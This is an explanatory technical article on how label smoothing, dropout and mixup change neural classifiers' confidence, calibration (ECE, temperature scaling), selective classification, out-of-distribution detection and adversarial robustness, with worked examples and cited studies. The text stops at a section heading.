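# How Label Smoothing, Dropout and Mixup Affect Robustness and Uncertainty Estimates

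## How a classifier reports confidence, what the three tricks change, and how reliability is tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1.

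Label smoothing, dropout and mixup are common ways to regularise this training, that is, to keep a network from fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Label smoothing softens the labels, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and mixup blends pairs of training examples. Engineers use them mainly because they tend to raise accuracy on new data. They are part of the training recipe, the full set of choices behind a model: loss, labels, data augmentation, regularisation and schedule. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing is so routine on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, that some papers use it without mentioning it.

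Accuracy measures how often a network is right. It does not measure whether the network's confidence drops when it is wrong or when the input belongs to no known class, or whether a tiny malicious change to the input can flip the answer. These properties matter to a hospital that wants to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, and a training method tuned only for accuracy can improve or worsen them.

### From logits to confidence

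For a given input, the last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction. That largest probability is the confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and fox, and a photograph of a cat gets the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them.

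Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, and the usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k,$$

where $q$ is the target. An ordinary label is "one-hot": $q$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The loss then reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class, which for the cat is $-\log 0.844 = 0.170$.

Doubling every logit, to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the prediction at "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.980 and lowers the loss to 0.021. Tripling the original logits gives a confidence of 0.997 and a loss of 0.003. The loss never reaches zero at any finite setting, so spreading the logits further always lowers it. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, which for the original logits is $-0.156$, $+0.114$ and $+0.042$. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push the cat logit up and the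 other two down, and they keep doing so, more and more weakly, as long as the confidence is below 1.

In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) warned that this can cause overfitting, and that a network adapts poorly when its largest logit is far above the rest. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe how this happens in large networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to do so. They followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. During one stretch of training, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

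### What the three tricks change

**Label smoothing** replaces the one-hot target $y$ with a mixture of that target and an even spread over all classes:

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ (some papers write it as $\alpha$) is the share of the label that gets spread. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three classes, the cat's target becomes 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Cross-entropy now reaches its minimum at finite logits, where the probabilities equal the smoothed target and the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.933/0.033)$, or about 3.3. At the doubled logits from above, the derivative on the cat logit is $0.980 - 0.933 \approx 0.046$, so training lowers that logit.

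He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate an optimal gap of about 9.1 for 1,000 classes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their formula differs slightly because it divides $\varepsilon$ among only the $K-1$ wrong classes, but with 1,000 classes the two versions agree to the second decimal. One-hot training lets the wrong classes' logits differ widely from one another. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) explains that smoothing instead encourages the same constant gap between the correct class's logit and every wrong one.

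Label smoothing comes from the Inception work of Szegedy and colleagues, who used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and reported a gain of about 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet. The gain is small, but the method requires changing only one line in the loss.

**Mixup** blends two training examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and applies the same weights to the inputs and to the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

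With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image and labels the result "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the blends tend to be. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly every $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1, and training becomes almost the same as training without mixup. At $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, and when the two classes differ, the larger entry of the label averages 0.75. Above 1, values of $\lambda$ near 0.5 become more likely. In the standard procedure, the network trains only on blended images but is tested on unblended ones.

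Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced the method in *mixup* (2017) to make networks behave roughly linearly between training examples, which they expected to reduce erratic predictions away from the training data. Like label smoothing, it spread largely because it takes a few lines of code and raises accuracy. When He and colleagues added tricks one after another to an ImageNet network, label smoothing raised accuracy from 77.9% to 78.3% and mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$ then raised it to 79.2%, though the mixup run also trained for 200 passes over the data instead of 120. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a closely related method that pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

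**Dropout** leaves inputs and labels alone and works on the inside of the network. For each training case it sets every hidden unit's output $h_j$ to zero with some probability $r$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = m_j h_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

At test time all the units are active, so their outgoing weights are multiplied by $1-r$ to compensate. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed dropout with $r = 0.5$ to keep units from depending on the presence of particular other units. Dropout became a default after a series of record results, including a drop in ImageNet error from 48.6% to 42.4% for a single network.

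They also read dropout as a cheap way to average many networks. A layer of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible masks. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, running the full network with halved weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all those thinned networks. (Some researchers keep the random masks on at test time and treat the scatter of the answers as a measure of uncertainty, which is a different use of the same device.)

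Label smoothing and mixup both remove the target of 1 that drives logits apart, although mixup does so only for blended inputs. Dropout keeps the one-hot target but makes it harder to fit, so any effect it has on confidence is less direct.

### Four tests of reliability

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure this on finite data, researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compare the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and take the weighted average of the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

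$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A lower ECE is better. ECE is probably the most widely used calibration measure, but a binned estimate only approximates the underlying quantity, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a rank-based estimate that comes closer. ECE also takes the absolute value of the error, so an overconfident network can have the same ECE as an underconfident one, whose stated confidence is lower than its accuracy.

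The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling. After training, an engineer divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. For the cat, $T = 2$ turns the logits into 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629. The classes keep the same order for each input, so accuracy doesn't change. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. The best temperature is typically above 1, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), because networks are commonly overconfident. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1.

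**Selective classification** lets the network decline to answer. It accepts an input if its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise rejects it, perhaps passing it to a human expert. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a procedure that sets the threshold so that risk stays below a chosen level with high probability. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the procedure could hold the error rate to 1% while the network answered more than 78% of inputs.

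A network's accuracy limits how well selective classification can work. Suppose the network is right on a share $a$ of all inputs. If its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, risk would be zero up to coverage $a$, and accuracy at any higher coverage $c$ would be $a/c$. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall below this limit and attribute part of the shortfall to ranking error, meaning that some wrong answers get high confidence and are accepted.

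**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** means flagging inputs unlike the training data, here mostly inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A softmax has no output for "none of these", so the network must assign even these inputs to a class, ideally with low confidence. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

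*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the MSP the standard baseline for both tasks. In its experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which is far too high for images outside its ten classes. But its confidence on CIFAR-10 images was higher still, so the MSP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 95%.

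**Adversarial robustness** is about inputs that someone has altered on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with a change so slight that a person might not notice it, chosen so that the network gets the class wrong. The tester fixes a budget $b$, the most by which any pixel may change, and reports accuracy under attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

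$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + b \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

They argue that this works because small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and changing each one by an amount too small to notice can shift a logit a long way if all the changes push the logit in the same direction.

FGSM takes one step and assumes that the loss is roughly a straight slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $s$, recomputes the gradient at each one, and after each step moves the image back inside the allowed set (the operation $\Pi$):

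$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + s \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\bigr)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that PGD is about as strong as an attack can get if it uses only gradients. They also used PGD for defence, by generating adversarial examples during training and training on them (adversarial training). Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD. A good score against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack is crude and because a model's gradients can mislead an attacker while adversarial examples still exist (gradient masking).

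*An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019) tests the same models with FGSM, ECE and OOD detection and reports each in its own column. A single "reliability" score would have hidden much of this detail, because the tests measure different things.

### Calibration and ranking can come apart

The sharpest difference is between calibration, which depends on the confidence values themselves, and the two rejection tasks, which depend only on the order of those values. For example, suppose networks A and B classify the same six images from a task with many classes. Both get the first four right and the last two wrong, but with different confidences.

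| Image | Answer | A | A, halved | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 2 | right | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 3 | right | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 4 | right | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **ECE** | | **0.26** | **0.46** | **0.00** |
| **AUROC, right against wrong** | | **100%** | **100%** | **0%** |

The ECE here uses five bins of width 0.2. For A, four predictions fall in the top bin, with average confidence 0.93 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.07. Two fall in the next bin down, with average confidence 0.64 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.64. The weighted average of these gaps gives an ECE of 0.26. Halving every confidence widens the gap on the right answers to 0.535 and narrows it on the wrong ones to 0.32, which raises the ECE to 0.46. Calibration gets much worse, but the ranking of the predictions stays the same.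 Both versions can therefore answer four of the six images with no errors, though the halved version needs a lower threshold because the original threshold of 0.8 would reject all six.

Network B shows the reverse. All six confidences fall in one bin, their average is 0.667, and four of the six answers are right, so the ECE is zero. But both errors are at the top of the confidence ranking. If only the four most confident answers are accepted, two of them are wrong, so the risk is 50%, compared with 33% when no answers are rejected.

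B looks calibrated partly because the bin is wide. A strictly calibrated network would be right more often at a confidence of 0.70 than at 0.63, so it could not give its errors the highest confidence. But even a strictly calibrated network can rank its predictions uselessly. If it gave every image a confidence of two-thirds and was right on two-thirds of them, it would be strictly calibrated with an AUROC of 50%. Similarly, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that two weather forecasters can both be calibrated and give different chances of rain for the same day.

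This is why temperature scaling improves ECE so much but barely helps rejection. Rabanser and Papernot find that such rescaling rarely changes the order of the scores, though it can when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input has only one competing class with non-negligible probability, 1 logit below the top class, and another input has nine, each 3.3 logits below. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75 at $T = 1$ but 0.62 and 0.37 at $T = 2$, so the order flips.

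The same arithmetic applies to a training trick. If it lowered confidence by a similar proportion everywhere, it would improve or worsen ECE, depending on where the network started, and leave rejection unchanged. But the change can be uneven. Suppose A is a network trained without some trick and B is the same network trained with it. A was overconfident, with average confidence 0.83 and accuracy 0.67. The trick brought average confidence down to 0.67 by lowering it about 0.28 on each right answer and raising it about 0.06 on each wrong one. B's most confident answers are now its mistakes, but an engineer who checked only accuracy and ECE would see no loss of accuracy and a perfect ECE, and would ship B.

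## Label smoothing and calibration

Label smoothing sets the confidence at which training stops raising the correct logit. That confidence depends on ε and the number of classes but not on the network's accuracy, so the same setting can improve one network's calibration and worsen another's.

### The best logit gap

With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the true class $y$ has probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and every wrong class has $\varepsilon/K$. Dividing the correct class's probability by that of a wrong class $j$ cancels the softmax denominators:

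$$\frac{p_y}{p_j} = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_j}} = e^{z_y - z_j}$$

Setting this ratio equal to the ratio of the two targets and taking logarithms gives the best gap:

$$z_y - z_j = \ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 classes, the gap is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5. For 1,000 classes it is $\ln 9001$, or about 9.1, which matches the value He and colleagues calculated. The gap grows because the same $\varepsilon$ is split among more classes, so each wrong class gets a smaller share, while the target confidence falls only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.9001.

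Suppose a 10-class network has a logit gap of 8 on a training image, which gives it a confidence of 0.997. Training then lowers the correct logit, as in the earlier cat example. It also raises all nine wrong logits, because each wrong class has a probability of about 0.0003, well below its target of 0.01.

### One target, different error rates

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, as Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) show in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*. A 10-class network of this kind that is right on 85% of test images with an average confidence of 0.97 therefore has an ECE of 12 percentage points. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers its confidence to about 0.91 on easy images and below that on harder ones. If the average falls to 0.87 and the network is still overconfident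 in every bin, its ECE falls to 2 points. This can happen without the network getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and smoothing can make it worse at this, as the next section discusses.

If a network trained with the same smoothing is right on 96% of test images but gives none of them a confidence above 0.91, its average confidence is at least 5 percentage points below its accuracy. The network is therefore underconfident, and its ECE is at least 5 points, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A test image could still get a confidence of 0.95, but training pushes confidences down from that level.

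Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, measured this kind of damage. Their CIFAR-10 network was 93.9% accurate with one-hot labels and had an ECE of 3.1%. Smoothing raised the ECE to 5.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and to 8.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Accuracy was highest, at 94.9%, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, but the ECE was then 34.7%. On ImageNet, where the network trained without smoothing was only 77.6% accurate, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cut the ECE from 10.5% to 6.0%. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the best setting for accuracy, smoothing no longer reduced the ECE.

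A cap on confidence doesn't explain their CIFAR-100 result. Mild smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raised the ECE from 9.4% to 13.8%, even though the plain network's accuracy of 76.5% was far below the training target of about 0.95. Stronger smoothing mostly raised the ECE further, which suggests underconfidence. If so, average confidence on test images must have been well below the target. This can happen because the network learns to match the target on training images, and its confidence can be much lower on test images.

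The best ε has to be found by experiment, and it tends to shrink as accuracy rises. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tried five values from 0.01 to 0.09 on four datasets. ECE was lowest at 0.01 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers, 95% accuracy) and at 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (90%). On CIFAR-100 (65%) and 20 Newsgroups (a text dataset, 73%), it was lowest at 0.09, the largest value they tried. They also trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, and the best ε fell as more data made the network more accurate.

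### The 2019 case for smoothing, and what smoothing erases

The idea that smoothing improves calibration goes back largely to Müller, Kornblith and Hinton's *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* They compared the ECE of a plain network, the same network after temperature scaling, and a network trained with smoothed labels.

| Task and network | Plain | Plain, temperature-scaled | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
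| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

They concluded that smoothing can calibrate a network without temperature scaling, which holds for these three networks. Temperature scaling calibrated each one slightly better, although they had not tuned ε much on ImageNet. The translation model also gave an early hint of a drawback, as the smoothed model had a worse cross-entropy on the true labels than the unsmoothed one at every temperature they tried.

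Müller and colleagues then looked at how smoothing changes the output of the network's second-to-last layer. They call each class's weight vector in the last layer its template, and a class's logit roughly measures how close this output is to the template. A constant gap between the correct logit and every wrong one therefore puts the output for each image near the correct class's template and equally far from all the others. To visualize this, they picked three classes at a time and projected the outputs for their images onto the plane through the three templates. With one-hot labels, each class formed a broad cloud. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the clouds shrank into tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle.

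One of their examples used toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). Under one-hot training, the two kinds of poodle lay close together and there was a continuous spread between the poodles and the tench, so a photograph's position carried some information about how much that particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing nearly erased that information. When the photograph shows a toy poodle, a smoothed label gives the miniature poodle and the tench the same target, so training pushes both logits toward the same value.

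The loss of information shows up in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with one-hot labels and dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images produced it. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, until it was only slightly above $\ln 2$. At exactly $\ln 2$, only the image's class, out of two, could be determined from the logits.

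Researchers disagree about how much this matters for distillation. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) accepts that smoothing erases information but argues that the benefits of a smoothed teacher generally outweigh the harm, because smoothing also helps separate similar classes. Zhou and colleagues found that students of smoothed teachers beat students of one-hot teachers on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and 11 points worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

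Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, offers a theoretical reason why this information goes while accuracy survives. An information bottleneck is a representation $T$ of the input $X$ that keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ while holding information about the input below some limit $r$:

$$\max\; I(T;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;T) \le r$$

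Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Kudo takes $T$ to be a class drawn from the network's output probabilities, and rewrites the smoothed loss for one example as

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log p_y + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) + \text{constant},$$

where $u$ is the even spread over all classes and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the network's output $p$ is from it. The first term rewards information about the label. The other pulls the outputs for all inputs toward the same distribution, and so limits what they reveal about the input. With 10 equally common classes, a perfect fit to one-hot labels carries $\ln 10$, or 2.30, units of information about the input, and a perfect fit to labels smoothed at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ carries 1.80.

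Kudo proves that this trade-off is optimal if the network is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. An optimal representation under a tight limit leaves out details that don't help identify the label, such as one poodle's resemblance to a tench.

Kudo's quantity concerns the predicted class, while the 2019 estimate concerns the logits, so the theory explains the kind of loss but not its size. The theory also does not cover datasets in which annotators gave the same input different labels, and Kudo finds that smoothing is not necessarily optimal for them.

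### Recalibrating both networks

The 2019 image experiments compared a label-smoothed network with a plain network that had been temperature-scaled. When held-out data is available, the smoothed network can be scaled too, so it is fairer to compare the networks after scaling both. Wang and colleagues made this comparison. They trained 32-layer image networks and a small text network, five times each, using ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and two other penalties on confidence. For each penalty, they chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours the penalised networks before recalibration. They then recalibrated every network by temperature scaling and, separately, by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin.

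| ECE | Plain | Smoothed | Plain, scaled | Smoothed, scaled | Plain, binned | Smoothed, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 1.84% | 0.72% | 1.35% | 0.68% | 0.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 0.95% | 2.54% | 0.74% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 1.35% | 1.37% | 1.27% | 2.01% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 5.85% | 3.11% | 5.22% | 2.52% | 2.67% |

Networks trained with label smoothing are better calibrated than plain networks in every comparison before temperature scaling, but worse in every comparison after it. Some of the differences after scaling are negligible, such as the 0.02 points on CIFAR-100, which is far smaller than the variation between runs, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is large. The best temperatures ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 for the plain networks and from 0.96 to 1.11 for the smoothed ones, so scaling had almost nothing to correct in the smoothed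 networks.

A single temperature cannot remove the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's average confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, but it was still overconfident on its least certain predictions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information about how hard each example is. For each training image, they recorded the point after which the network always classified it correctly, assuming that hard images reach this point later. In networks trained without label smoothing, the largest logit varied widely and partly reflected this difficulty, whereas in smoothed networks it was nearly the same for easy and hard images.

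They also tracked the ECE during training, using the best possible temperature at each stage. With smoothing, the ECE fell and then rose again, and it rose earlier and further for larger ε. They conjecture that late in training the network starts to fit the hard images while the penalty limits its confidence on the easy ones, until the hard and easy images become difficult to distinguish.

To test the idea in the opposite direction, they built a loss that gives extra weight to examples on which the network is already confident. The loss made networks more overconfident, as intended, but after temperature scaling they had a lower ECE than plain networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Overconfidence that a single temperature can correct may be a smaller problem than average confidence that matches accuracy only because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out.

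Temperature scaling needs held-out labelled data that resemble the inputs the system will receive, whereas smoothing gives some protection even when no one recalibrates. Smoothing can also raise accuracy. The experiment may have been somewhat unfair to smoothing, because ε was chosen for the best ECE before temperature scaling rather than after it, though the tracked ECE suggests that a smaller ε would mainly bring the result closer to that of a plain network.

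*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, October 2026) addresses part of that last objection. Horowitz and Gal tuned every method by its cross-entropy on validation data and reported cross-entropy on test data, before and after temperature scaling. Cross-entropy reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so any accuracy that smoothing adds improves its score. After scaling, smoothing was still worse than plain training in all five image settings (0.219 against 0.186 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for instance). But it was clearly better on 20 Newsgroups (0.636 against 0.731) and slightly better on Helena, a tabular dataset. The 20 Newsgroups result appears to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who found a higher ECE for smoothing there after scaling. The two studies used different networks and measures, and either difference could explain the conflict.

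Horowitz and Gal also found that temperature scaling shrank the differences between training methods. On the CIFAR datasets, ECE ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% across methods before scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after. Fitting a single temperature therefore gives much of the benefit of methods that simply lower confidence.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion less directly. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) tested its post-hoc method on networks trained in several ways, including with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and lowered ECE further in each case. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the method cut ECE from 3.65% to 0.52%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team in which temperature scaling reduced ECE by 85% to 95% for every network tested on cervical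 cell images.

Temperature scaling has a weakness when people disagree about the right label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used images and sentence pairs that many people had labelled to compare a temperature fitted to single labels with calibration fitted to the full spread of human answers. The single-label version had a worse Brier score, a squared-error measure of probability forecasts, in all nine configurations, by between 0.002 and 0.134. Ordinary label smoothing is not an obvious remedy, because it softens every label equally, whether or not the annotators agree.

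### Changing who gets smoothed, or where the share goes

Several variants try to keep the benefit of smoothing without treating every example and every wrong class alike.

**Smoothing by adversarial robustness**

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the smallest change to each test image that flipped the network's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack. The trend was generally the same on ImageNet, except that the network was fairly well calibrated on the very easiest images to attack.

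Their method therefore gives each group of training images its own smoothing strength $\varepsilon_r$ and adjusts it after every pass over the data. If $t_r$ is the target for the correct class in group $r$, the update is

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \eta\,\bigl(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon_r = (1 - t_r)\,\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the confidence and accuracy come from validation images of similar robustness. Suppose a group in a 10-class task has a target of 0.95, a validation confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. With $\eta = 0.1$, the target drops to 0.94 and $\varepsilon_r$ rises from about 0.056 to 0.067. If the group becomes underconfident, the target rises again.

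Qin and colleagues report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing on all three datasets, particularly on images with added noise, blur or simulated weather. Running the attacks once on a plain network, before the main training, was accurate enough for the sorting. One drawback is that, unlike ordinary smoothing, the method needs held-out labels throughout training.

**Virtual classes.** Zhou and colleagues propose moving the smoothed share to $V$ virtual classes, which are extra outputs that correspond to no real class. The correct class gets a target of $1-\varepsilon$, each virtual class gets $\varepsilon/V$, and every wrong real class keeps a target of zero. After training, they discard the virtual outputs and apply the softmax to the real ones alone, so confidence can again approach 1.

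Wrong real classes no longer share a positive target, so their logits can differ and keep information about similarity. At the strengths that gave the best accuracy, the ECE was 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and 3.7% on ImageNet, compared with 3.1%, 9.4% and 10.5% for one-hot labels. The advantage persisted after temperature scaling. In the distillation test, students of these teachers also did better than students of one-hot teachers on all four datasets. The calibration gain is an experimental finding with weaker theoretical support, because a target of zero still pushes every wrong real logit down without limit, and the loss sets no finite optimal gap among the real classes.

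Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, penalise a logit gap only when it exceeds a chosen margin. In Horowitz and Gal's 2026 comparison, their method beat ordinary label smoothing after temperature scaling in four of the five image settings, but it beat plain training in only one, on Tiny-ImageNet.

**Smoothing from variational learning.** Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, arrive at example-by-example smoothing without designing it. Variational learning trains a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting of them. In the simplest case, with two classes and a linear model, they show that each training step equals an ordinary step with the label $y_i$ replaced by $y_i + n_i$, where

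$$n_i = \sigma(\bar f_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(f_i)\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the two-class version of the softmax, $\bar f_i$ is the logit at the average weights, and the expectation is over the distribution of weights. For an average logit of 2 with variance 1, the two terms are about 0.88 and 0.84, so $n_i$ is about 0.04. A label of 0, which contradicts the prediction, becomes 0.04 and has slightly less effect on the weights. A label of 1 becomes 1.04, whereas ordinary smoothing would lower it. The shift is largest for examples near the boundary between the classes and for those whose logits are most uncertain. The formula is only approximate for neural networks, but among handwritten digits, the largest shifts did go to oddly drawn ones.

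Yang and colleagues' variational method suits data with wrong labels. When they switched 20% of CIFAR-100 training labels to a neighbouring class, it was 9.1 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary smoothing. In their main experiments they measured accuracy but not ECE, so the results give little reason to choose the method for calibration.

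## Label smoothing and the rejection of likely errors

A selective classifier works only if its right answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that smoothed networks give easy and hard images nearly the same largest logit, so smoothing may make errors harder to reject. Surveys of ImageNet networks also suggested this, because they found many accurate classifiers whose confidence poorly separated correct answers from errors.

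### Accurate networks that reject badly

In *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from public repositories. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network that classifies about 86% of images correctly, was the worst at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. No threshold brought its accuracy on accepted images above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), classifies only about 74% of images correctly, yet its accuracy exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Another vision transformer reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of images.

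Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never had an error rate below 5% on the images it accepted, and at low coverage its error rate rose as the confidence threshold became stricter. They noticed that networks with similar problems tended to be underconfident, whereas networks that gave many predictions a confidence above 0.999 usually ranked them well. They suspected that label smoothing and mixup were responsible.

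Xia and colleagues later checked the training recipes of several poor performers and found label smoothing in those of both generations of EfficientNet, among others. This is only a correlation, since the networks also differ in architecture, training data and augmentation. Galil and colleagues also list label smoothing in the recipes of some of their best-performing vision transformers, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this from the original papers or code.

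### Changing only ε

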